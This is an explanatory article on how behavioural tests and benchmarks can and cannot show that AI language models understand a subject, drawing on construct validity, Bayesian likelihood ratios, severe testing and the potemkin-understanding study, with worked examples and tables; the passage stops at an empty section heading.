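# Behavioural tests for understanding in AI systems, and when they stop being informative

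## What is a behavioural test for understanding?

A behavioural test judges a system only by what it outputs in response to set tasks. In a school exam, for example, the examiner can't look inside a pupil's head, so he or she marks the script and infers from the mark what the pupil has grasped. Researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems in much the same way, often to find out whether a system understands a subject or only produces right answers about it. In the ordinary sense, understanding a subject means grasping the connections between its parts well enough to handle new cases. The question matters in practice because the decision to let a chatbot act as a therapist could depend on what people think it understands, as Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out in their 2026 review, *Machine understanding*.

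### From a conversation to a score

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. He thought it absurd to settle the original question by looking at how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", since that would amount to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He was writing about thinking, but the same approach works for understanding, because it replaces a term nobody has managed to define with a test whose result anyone can check.

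The game's weak point is the interrogator, because people readily see minds in things, as Trott observes in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* (2022). Early programs such as ELIZA could persuade them with stock phrases like "And how does that make you feel?" (Language models have since passed the Turing test, according to *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025).) Researchers wanted something less dependent on one person's impression, so they turned to fixed sets of questions with known answers, such as the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a system can resolve ambiguous pronouns, and SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes how natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, now mostly studies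 understanding through tasks that researchers believe require it.

Most systems given these tests today are language models. A language model is essentially a probability distribution over sequences of words. In Trott's example, a model of English should give "salt and pepper" a higher probability than "salt and computer". The simplest models count how often words occur. Current ones are large neural networks, which are programs with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers tune these values on an enormous body of text until the network predicts words well. They then train the network further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds usefully to questions. They may also connect it to tools such as web search.

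A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics that is meant to measure reasoning over several steps. Its items are word problems with short answers. An evaluator gives the model every problem, and a program compares the model's final answers with the stored ones. The score is the share of answers that match exactly. If people work through the same items, their average score gives a human baseline.

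That last step is often missing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Four in five used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. About a third compared the results with a human baseline, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. So a paper that reports a score of 90 per cent often does not show what people would have scored, or whether the difference from another model's 88 per cent could be due to chance.

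### The ability behind the score

A student who has followed a history course all year panics in the exam and hands in half a script. Another, who memorised model answers to last year's paper the night before, meets almost the same questions and gets a higher mark. Performance is what each student wrote under those conditions. Competence is the underlying ability the exam was meant to reveal, and the marks understate the first student's competence and overstate the second's. Chen and colleagues note that an AI system's performance may likewise hide an ability that would appear under other conditions, or may suggest more ability than the system has.

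This exam lacks construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. An exam on the same syllabus with new questions and a generous time limit would have higher construct validity, because nerves and a good memory for last year's answers would affect the marks less.

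A less obvious case is AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates take without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these problems would not predict its performance on larger numbers, so the score is not enough to establish mathematical ability in general. In their review, 53 per cent of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity. Most papers (78 per cent) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Understanding is clearly a contested term too, so testers need to define it before they can tell whether a test measures it.

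### Three accounts of understanding

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, stay closest to Turing. For them, to understand a subject is to answer questions about it well enough, and most of their paper goes into making "well enough" exact. The tester first fixes a scope, meaning a set of questions together with the probability of drawing each one. A scope for arithmetic might be every sum, difference, product and quotient of two numbers up to a million. Natural rewordings of a question belong to the scope as well, so that success cannot hang on one phrasing. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 counts as ridiculous. The agent understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

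- its average score reaches a passing grade, for example 0.7;
- the probability of a ridiculous answer is negligible, for example below 0.001.

Under this definition, a system can understand and still make ordinary mistakes. It can also answer "I don't know", which would score close to zero as a reply to "what is 1 + 1?" but high on a problem that mathematicians have not solved.

Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, so the tester draws a random sample. A small sample is enough to check the passing grade: if the average is 0.9 over 100 questions, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true average is above 0.81. Ridiculous answers are harder to rule out because they are rare. If an agent gives them at a true rate *r*, the chance that *n* independent questions produce none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives roughly 3/*n*, which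 is the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate after *n* answers with no ridiculous ones. After 1,000 such answers, the tester can therefore conclude only that the rate is below about 0.003. For an agent to have a 95 per cent chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, its rate must be no higher than about 0.0005. Testing 10,000 answers and finding no ridiculous ones would establish this, but 1,000 would be too few. If human markers cost $10 an answer, marking 10,000 answers costs $100,000, and the test must be repeated whenever the developer retrains the model.

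Explanations can reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask. An agent that shows the procedure it uses to multiply has in effect answered every multiplication question, so the tester can ask about something else. But this works only if the agent really used the procedure it gave and would apply it every time, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that they are assuming both.

They intend this as a definition of understanding as well as a way to measure it. On their view, once the behaviour fits, there is nothing more to find out, though many disagree. In 2024 they also concluded that the language models of the time could not be said to understand any nontrivial domain, in part because the models were "occasionally downright ridiculous". *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) calls it hard to maintain that the leading models do not understand language at all, though *Agentic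 Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided. Understanding language is also not quite the same as understanding a domain. A model might understand English and still fail the two conditions in contract law, and only a sample of questions on contract law would show whether it does.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, start by asking what people need the concept of understanding for. A patient choosing a doctor wants robust competence, which holds up in unfamiliar cases, but can see only a small part of the doctor's past work, most of it routine. So people use understanding, a grasp of how things connect, as a proxy for robust competence because it is quicker to check. A new driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge reaches red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid keeps the engine from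 overheating and that a faulty thermostat can block its flow, and so can work out which repair will help. Queloz and Beckmann treat competence as a property of behaviour and understanding as a property of how a mind is organised, so two people with identical track records can differ in understanding.

More precisely, they hold that a system understands a domain if it has a mental model that preserves the relations between the domain's parts and thereby makes data about the domain easier to predict and to compress. Prediction and compression go together because whatever a model predicts needs no separate storage. The string ABABABAB shrinks to "repeat AB". In symbols, a model *M* compresses data *D* when

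*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*) < *L*(*D*),

where *L* is the length of a description in bits and *L*(*D*|*M*) covers whatever the model leaves unexplained. Kepler's three laws did this for two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations. Compression alone is not enough, though. A stenographer could also shorten Brahe's tables, by abbreviating the terms that recur, and would be no better at predicting where Venus will be next month. The stenographer has found structure in the notation, and Kepler found it in the planets.

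Since no tester can observe a mental model directly, the account gives five signs of one. Someone who understands can usually state the principle behind an answer, predict new data, solve hard problems of an unfamiliar kind and say what would have happened under different conditions. The fifth sign is the pattern of their mistakes. A student whose model of falling bodies leaves out air resistance will be wrong about feathers and parachutes, always in the same direction, while the errors of a student with no model will show no such pattern. A benchmark score omits this evidence because it counts errors without recording where they occur. Queloz and Beckmann treat all five signs as fallible, but trust them because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to show them consistently without the mental model.

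Chen and colleagues provide a way to sort such views without choosing between them. They start from the question "Does S understand T?" and require anyone who makes the claim to specify both S and T. S might be a language model on its own, the same model with access to the internet, or the model together with a person who coaches it through a problem. T might be the meanings of English words or the rules of English syntax. The person must also specify the sense of "understand". On an ability-based account, understanding consists in the right pattern of performance, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition fits here. On a model-based account, it consists in the right internal representations or procedures, and Queloz and Beckmann's view is closer to this. Either account can add a requirement about history, for instance that a system's grasp of strawberries must trace back in some way to actual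 strawberries. Some philosophers would also require conscious experience, but whether a system is conscious is a separate question, and Trott argues that research on language understanding will make progress only if it keeps the two apart.

The choice of account can reverse the verdict on which of two systems understands better. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements, and EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², the textbook formula. On one assessment LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION 76 per cent, because the table holds real measurements and the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with the score must say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, but someone who treats the score as indirect evidence of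 what is inside the program can prefer EQUATION, which, unlike the table, represents how distance depends on time.

Yet a tester can tell the two programs apart without looking inside either one, by asking about a time that is not in the table. EQUATION still gives a sensible prediction, but LOOK-UP has nothing to return. A random sample from a scope that covered every time up to, say, ten seconds would reveal the difference just as well. The original assessment missed it because it tested only times that were in the table.

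## How does a passed test count as evidence of understanding?

The question about a time outside LOOK-UP's table was informative because only one of the two programs could answer it. Similarly, passing any test is good evidence of understanding if a system that understands would probably pass and one that doesn't would probably fail.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule turns this comparison into arithmetic. The tester starts with some odds that the system understands and, after seeing it pass, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

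posterior odds = prior odds × *P*(pass | understands) / *P*(pass | does not understand).

The vertical bar means "given that". Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model understands contract law, and she gives it a multiple-choice test. She judges that a model that understands would pass with a probability of 0.95 and a model that doesn't would pass with a probability of 0.05, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the model passes, her odds that it understands contract law rise from 0.25 to 4.75, a probability of about 83 per cent.

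She then notices that the right option is nearly always the longest of the four. A model could pass by picking the longest option, so she raises the probability of a pass without understanding to 0.90. The ratio falls to 1.06 and her posterior probability to about 21 per cent, so the same answers are now almost no evidence of understanding.

*A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) reproduces a conventional scale on which a likelihood ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one between 10 and 30 is strong. These labels describe only the strength of the evidence, and the conclusion also depends on the prior. A sceptic who gave the model a 2 per cent chance of understanding before the test would raise that to about 28 per cent after a pass with a ratio of 19. The sceptic and the evaluator would still disagree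 about the model, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

An evaluator can also work out how informative a test is likely to be before running it. Van Dongen and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio for each possible result, ignore its sign, and average these values, weighting each by the probability of that result. A value of zero means that the result will not change the odds. With base-10 logarithms, the contract-law test has a value of 1.28 if length provides no clues and about 0.05 if it does.

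The arithmetic works for any account of understanding, but the rival explanations of a pass differ. Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding by behaviour, so the rival explanation is that the system would do badly on the rest of the scope. Queloz and Beckmann must also consider the possibility that the system would do well across the whole scope without having the right mental model. The same pass will therefore often be weaker evidence of understanding in Queloz and Beckmann's sense.

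### Many items, one shortcut

Most tests have many items, and evidence from separate items can add up quickly. Suppose the evaluator switches to true-or-false statements. A model that understands contract law marks every statement correctly, and a model that guesses is right half the time, so each right answer has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the items are independent, the ratios multiply, so ten right answers have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That would raise the evaluator's probability that the model understands contract law from 20 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

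Independence here means that, among models that don't understand, success on one item is no guide to success on the next. That fails if the same trick works on all of them. Perhaps the person who wrote the statements put "always" or "never" into the false ones and kept both words out of the true ones. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model without understanding has picked up this cue, and that otherwise it guesses. The probability that it gets all ten right is

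0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.301.

The ratio for passing all ten is now 1/0.301, or about 3.3, and the evaluator ends up 45 per cent confident that the system understands. A thousand more statements of the same kind would make lucky guessing even less likely, but the 30 per cent would remain, so the ratio could never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

The evaluator could improve the test by adding one different item, a true statement that contains the word "always". If a model that relies on the cue would get this item right only one time in ten, the ratio for passing all eleven items is about 33 and the posterior probability is 89 per cent.

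Evaluators have good reason to worry about common causes like this in real benchmarks. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, point out that a language model may reach a right answer by reasoning, completing a memorised pattern, searching with a tool or making a lucky association, and that a single accuracy score can't distinguish between these. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes current scores as a mixture of memorised questions and answers, generalisation from similar examples and reliance on surface patterns. Memorisation is an especially troublesome alternative explanation because a model that has seen the answer to one published item has quite possibly seen the answers to the others.

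The total score also leaves out evidence from the individual items. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), a study of agents that had to reach rewards, related each success and failure to features of the task and used the pattern to estimate two abilities for each agent. One agent succeeded 54 per cent of the time and did worse when the reward was small, far away or behind it at the start. An agent that succeeded at random on 54 per cent of the tasks would have the same score but would not show that pattern.

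### Telling models apart and telling explanations apart

Evaluators want a test to distinguish between models and between explanations for their scores, and these two aims are easy to confuse. A test distinguishes between models if their scores differ by more than measurement error. It distinguishes between explanations if its results are more probable when a model understands than when it relies on something else, such as memory or shortcuts.

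*Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) ranks models without explaining their scores. The study used reference models with success rates from 14 to 82 per cent to divide the ranking into seven intervals, then used Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability that a new model belonged in each. It placed DeepSeek-R1, for example, between OpenAI's o3-mini-high and o1. This is useful for comparing models' scores, but the calculation doesn't estimate how a model without understanding would have scored. The method could rank models even if they differed only in how many of the answers they had memorised.

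Tests of Centaur, a language model trained to predict how people behave in psychology experiments, show each kind of discrimination without the other. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of 160 experiments, so these comparisons discriminate very well between models. But in a comment on Deborah Mayo's blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objects that none of the 160 comparisons changed the materials to test a hypothesis. When he and his colleagues changed them, they found that Centaur could often recall 256 digits in a memory task where people manage about seven. This is strong evidence against the claim that Centaur remembers digits the way a person does. The same task would probably be useless for ranking current language models, though, since most of them could repeat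 the digits.

The dispute was about whether Centaur resembles human cognition, not whether it understands. According to Bowers, an editor at *Nature* replied that Centaur's creators had acknowledged it was not a theory and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. Bowers answered that it is hardly extreme to expect a model of human short-term memory to have a limited short-term memory. The editor's reply is reasonable if Centaur is only a tool for prediction, but it doesn't defend the stronger claim that Centaur explains how people think.

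A claim about understanding needs more support than a ranking does. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the more abstract the conclusion drawn from a benchmark score, the stronger the conditions it requires and the more ways the inference can fail.

One way to meet those conditions is to look for items for which the explanations predict different results. *Testing the limits of natural language models* (2022) proposed choosing test sentences for which models make different predictions, then comparing those predictions with people's judgements. Each model served as a possible explanation of how people judge sentences, so the chosen sentences could distinguish between the explanations.

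*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks in constructed languages to test for abstraction that depends on meaning. These tasks were difficult for models that had done well on established benchmarks. The paper rejects the explanation that its tasks simply measure a different ability, because much of what people call reasoning requires sensitivity to meaning. It argues that a more plausible explanation is that many benchmarks were never shown to require this ability. That fits the results, although the difficulty of the new tasks alone can't show which benchmark scores came from something other than the intended ability. The paper doesn't recommend its tasks as new benchmarks, and they could be poor at ranking models but still informative about how models succeed.

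### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025), a philosopher of statistics, sets a similar requirement without using prior probabilities. A claim must agree with the data, and it must also be highly probable that the claim would have done worse on the test if it had been false. She calls this probability the severity with which the claim has passed.

A model that doesn't understand has a 0.05 chance of passing the contract-law test, so a pass supports the claim of understanding with a severity of 0.95. Once the evaluator notices that the right options are longer, the severity drops to 0.10. The severity for the true-or-false statements is 0.70, and adding more statements with the same flaw can't raise it.

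Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, applied this standard to claims that neural networks see as people do. Mayo's blog post describes one of the experiments they have in mind. People and networks learn to sort objects into categories that depend on how the parts are arranged, but they aren't told that the arrangement matters. Both do well at first. The experimenters then rearrange the same parts, so that what was above is now below. People put the altered object in a different category, but the networks don't, apparently because they had learned to recognise the parts. The earlier trials could not have revealed this, so success on them was no evidence that the networks had learned to use the arrangement.

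*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (June 2026), a study of language models, shows how a control can make a test more severe. It examined a "skill" for writing code that draws on the ideas of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientists should try to refute their theories. A model might write better code with the skill than without it because of the structure of the instructions, whatever their content, so the study also tested a version that supplied only the labels. With a very small model, the labels-only and structured versions raised the best result from eight attempts by about 20 to 22 points, and the study found no clear difference between the full skill and the labels alone. Without the labels-only version, the researchers could easily have credited Popper's ideas with the improvement.

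*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the same logic to algorithms that make predictions about people or events. It treats the claim that an algorithm predicts the intended thing as a hypothesis, and designs a test that the algorithm will very probably fail if the claim is false.

### Where the two accounts part

Severity and the likelihood ratio both depend on the chance of a pass without understanding, so they usually point the same way. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) combines a test's two success rates into a quantity called leverage,

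Λ = (1 − β)/α,

where 1 − β is the probability of a positive result if the effect is real and α is the probability of one if it isn't. For a pass or a fail, this is just the likelihood ratio. The paper calls leverage only "severity-like", because Mayo also cares about which specific error a test could have detected.

Severity can be high even when the likelihood ratio is low. Suppose a contract-law test is so hard that only 2 per cent of models that understand contract law would pass, along with 1 per cent of models that don't. The severity of a pass is 0.99, but the likelihood ratio is only 2. Mayo leaves open how to measure the agreement between a claim and the data, so she could reject the pass as evidence on that ground, but not on the severity figure alone.

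The Bayesian and severe-testing accounts also treat unlikely rival explanations differently. Suppose the evaluator believes there is only a 1 per cent chance that a model without understanding has learned the cue about "always" and "never". Ten right answers then have a ratio of about 91, which the conventional scale counts as very strong evidence. A Bayesian accepts this because such models seem rare. But the ten statements could not have exposed a model that used the cue, so a severe tester would want an item that could.

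Mayo also warns against choosing a weak rival. Seeing one white swan gives an infinite likelihood ratio in favour of "90 per cent of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but does little to rule out 30 per cent being white. Similarly, ten right answers favour understanding over guessing by 1,024 to 1 but don't favour it over the cue. A Bayesian can avoid this mistake by including every plausible rival in the denominator, as in the calculation with the 30 per cent chance. Mayo accepts that her objection concerns tests that compare selected hypotheses, not Bayesian inference in general.

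Van Dongen and colleagues use the same swans to argue that a test can be severe only relative to an alternative. They also criticise Mayo's example of an accident at a water plant, where the cooling system leaks warm water. The average of 100 readings is 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1, and a true average of 153 would be an emergency. Mayo's method gives a severity of about 0.16 to the claim that the true average is above 153, whether the normal temperature is 150 or 100. They think it should matter that 152 is far above a normal temperature of 100. The objection has some merit, but the method also gives a severity of about 0.97 to the claim that the true average is above 150, which would be alarming if the normal temperature were 100.

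The deepest disagreement is over whether it matters how researchers obtained the result. Suppose a developer searches twenty topics in a benchmark, finds one that the model passes and claims that the model understands it. If the chance of passing each topic without understanding is 0.05 and the topics are independent, a model that understands none of them has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one. Mayo would count the search against the claim. On the Bayesian account, the likelihood ratio for the chosen topic is still 19, though the nineteen failures may be a reason to start with a lower prior. Mayo replies that the problem is the test's ability to find errors, not how believable the claim was beforehand.

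Mayo raises the same concern about testers who keep collecting data until the result looks significant. Under the standard Bayesian view, a given set of answers has the same weight whether or not the tester planned to stop there. She points out that a tester who stops only on a significant result can eventually reject a true hypothesis of no effect.

Fixing two exact hypotheses in advance limits the risk of strongly misleading evidence. If one hypothesis is true, the probability of getting a likelihood ratio of at least 19 in favour of the other is at most 1/19, or about 5 per cent. But "does not understand" is rarely an exact hypothesis, since it covers guessing, memory and every possible shortcut.

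Van Dongen and colleagues agree that the ratio ignores these features of the procedure once the data are collected. They would deal with severity earlier, by designing experiments around hypotheses that make specific and contrasting predictions. Mayo answers that people can still report strong evidence for a poorly tested claim afterwards. Her concern is serious for AI evaluation because developers often choose which results to publish. A Bayesian can account for that choice only if the developer reveals how many tests it tried.

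### The disputed probability

Both accounts require an estimate of how often a system would pass without understanding, which the test score doesn't provide. The table uses the contract-law test again, with a prior of 20 per cent and a 0.95 chance that a system with understanding would pass. The only input that varies is the estimate in the left-hand column.

| Chance of a pass without understanding | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding after a pass | Severity |
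|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95 | 96% | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 83% | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 4.75 | 54% | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 32% | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% | 0.10 |

Two evaluators can therefore watch the same model pass the same test and reach very different conclusions without either miscalculating. They can narrow the gap by giving the test to a system known to lack the ability (a negative control) and counting how often it passes. This works only if they agree on which systems lack the ability.

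The false-belief task shows why a passed test may not be evidence of understanding. In this task, a story character has an outdated belief, for instance about where an object is, and the reader must predict what the character will do. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave the task to 41 language models with publicly available weights and found that models trained on the statistics of language can become sensitive to what a character believes. Larger models were more sensitive. However, no model fully accounted for how a character's beliefs affect people's answers, so human reasoning about beliefs may also depend on something besides language.

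The study's results are compatible with two readings. A sceptic could conclude that word statistics are enough to pass the test, and so raise their estimate of how likely a system is to pass without understanding. Someone else could say that the models learned to understand beliefs from text, so their passes are not examples of passing without understanding.

Consciousness is a separate question from understanding, but researchers studying it in AI have faced the same kind of disagreement. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), from the AI Cognition Initiative at Rethink Priorities, applies Bayesian updating to the question of whether AI systems are conscious. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the model uses more than 200 indicators and 13 different stances on what consciousness is. The combined evidence counted against consciousness in language models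 from 2024, though not decisively. Stances that emphasise cognition gave much higher probabilities than those that emphasise biology.

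## Why can tests designed for people mislead about AI systems?

People rarely pass an exam without understanding the subject, as examiners know from long experience. Developers often give the same exams to language models. Common benchmarks include questions from medical exams, the SAT (used in American university admissions) and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams that American pupils take for university credit. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) argues that these exams are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand subjects in the same ways people do.

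### Keystone sets

An exam asks very few of the possible questions about a subject. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, those few are enough to test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. A haiku, for example, has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5, 8 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single poem can expose the mistake.

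To make this exact, they take the set *X* of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept. For the haiku, *X* contains poems and also possible definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function

*f* : *X* → {0, 1},

which assigns 1 to the strings it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations that people can have, and every member of it other than *f*\* is a way for a person to misunderstand the concept. A keystone set *S* is then a minimal set of strings such that

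if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who judges every string in *S* correctly must have the correct interpretation. "Minimal" means that leaving out any string would break this guarantee.

For example, suppose people have only three interpretations of "haiku": the correct one, the 5-8-5 one, and one under which any three-line poem counts. The table shows which of four poems count as haiku under each interpretation. Its last column adds a rule that nobody in the example follows, which is to check only whether the middle line has seven syllables.

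| Syllables per line | Correct | 5-8-5 | Any three lines | Seven in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 8, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 7, 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

People who believe in 5-8-5 would misjudge the 5-7-5 poem, and people who accept any three lines would misjudge the 4-4-4 poem, so these two poems form a keystone set. Both groups would misjudge the 5-8-5 poem, so it is a keystone set by itself. But a model that checks only whether the middle line has seven syllables would judge all three poems correctly and then wrongly accept the 6-7-6 poem as a haiku.

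Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were said to be facades with nothing behind them. A string that such a model gets wrong, like the 6-7-6 poem, is a potemkin. Their main result is that keystones are valid tests for models if *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations that language models can have, equals *F*ₕ. This condition is stronger than necessary, because the test would also work if models had only some of the human misunderstandings, or had strange ones that the keystones happened to catch. The test fails if a model can have a wrong interpretation and still pass.

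This is the likelihood ratio problem again. By definition, people cannot pass a keystone set without understanding the concept, but the probability that a model can do so is unknown. A high score still supports a narrower conclusion. A model that gets 95 per cent on a random sample of AP questions should get about 95 per cent on other AP questions drawn in the same way, much as Leyton-Brown and Shoham's samples support conclusions about the scope they come from. Concluding that the model can do everything else a person with that score could do requires the assumption about potemkins.

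Under this definition, a single wrong answer makes an interpretation differ from *f*\*, so a poet who miscounts the syllables in one line counts as misunderstanding the concept of a haiku. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's passing grade allows for such ordinary mistakes, and anyone testing for potemkins has to distinguish them from real misunderstanding.

### Explaining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for one kind of potemkin, in which a model can explain a concept but can't use it. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it has to complete a poem whose third line should rhyme with "out", it supplies "soft". Asked whether the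 two words rhyme, it answers that they don't.

The experiment covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The seven models were Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, all from 2024 or early 2025. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct, which is 211 out of 224. If a model defined a concept correctly, they tested it on three further tasks:

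- classifying, in which the model says whether an example is a true instance of the concept;
- generating, in which it writes an instance that meets extra conditions, such as a haiku about friendship that includes the word "shield";
- editing, in which it changes an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one.

The researchers wrote some examples of literary techniques themselves and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples. For the biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and paid experts to identify the biases in each post.

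They call the share of wrong answers after a correct definition the potemkin rate. It was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. (The main table of the conference version prints 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models average 0.55, as the paper's appendix also has it.)

The 0.55 is double the actual error rate, which was about 27.5 per cent. A model that guessed would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing correspond to a rate of 1. A model would get 0.55 if it knew the answer to 45 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest.

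An online critic who wanted plain error rates halved all three columns of the results. This is right for the classification column but wrong for the other two, because according to the caption, the researchers scaled only the classification values. The counts confirm this. Each model generated one example for each of the nine game-theory concepts, and Gemini 2.0 has a potemkin rate of 1.00 on that task. That is nine failures out of nine, and halving it would give four and a half failures, which is impossible.

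| Model | Classifying (doubled) | Classifying (plain errors) | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
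| All models | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

These averages hide large differences between subjects. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 failed every generating task in game theory but only two of twelve in literature. Some game-theory failures may have little to do with the concepts. A typical task was to produce a table of payoffs with no repeated numbers, and a program checked the result, so a model that understood the concept could still fail by repeating a number.

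### Would people do better?

The argument depends on a contrast with people, but the study had no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make. Some of these examples are persuasive. GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then gave 4 as the missing side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2.

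Other examples are more doubtful. In one task, the model had to write a sentence showing the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice you. It wrote that the speaker felt all eyes were on them, "even though I know they probably aren't". The researchers counted this as a failure, presumably because the speaker knows the feeling is mistaken, but a psychology student could easily have written the same sentence.

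People also memorise definitions. A pupil can recite "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" and still be unable to pick out a haiku. If this happens, then *F*ₕ includes an interpretation that matches the textbook definition but misclassifies poems, so the definition isn't a keystone even for people. The models' failures would then reflect a weakness that people share, though it may be much more common in models. Giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly would show how large the difference is.

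Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a single definition may be too little evidence of understanding. They say we might not trust a student who states the quadratic formula until we had seen them apply it a few times. So they also simulated larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, and counted a model as understanding the concept if it then classified ten more examples correctly. On average, the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with the definition and four classifications.

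They call this a modest improvement. Four correct answers give a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, compared with 16 if models without understanding were guessing. But even a person who was right 95 per cent of the time would get ten in a row only about 60 per cent of the time, and any mistakes in the answer key would lower that further.

The answer key may be unreliable, because it is hard to tell from a Reddit post whether its author has a particular bias. The researchers labelled each post according to the majority view of three experts. All seven models did worse at classifying biases than game-theory examples, with average doubled error rates of about 0.69 for biases and 0.42 for game theory. Models may be worse at psychology, but unreliable labels would produce the same pattern.

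Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, an online display of the benchmark's items and the models' answers, includes a case that looks like a marking error. Two people are going on a date, and each can dress up or dress down. The model has to change their payoffs to make the game symmetric, meaning that payoffs depend on what the players do, not on who they are. Gemini 2.0 gave each person a payoff of 2 if they both dress up, 5 if they both dress down and −10 if they dress differently. That game is symmetric, but the answer is marked incorrect, while GPT-4o's nearly identical answer is marked correct. The display cuts off long answers, so Gemini may have made a mistake later in its answer.

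The gap between explaining and applying remains despite these objections. The triangle and the rhyme are plain failures, and an answer key would have to be very bad to account for errors on 40 per cent of the generating and editing tasks. The objections mostly cast doubt on the size of the gap and on the claim that no human would show it.

### Models that disagree with themselves

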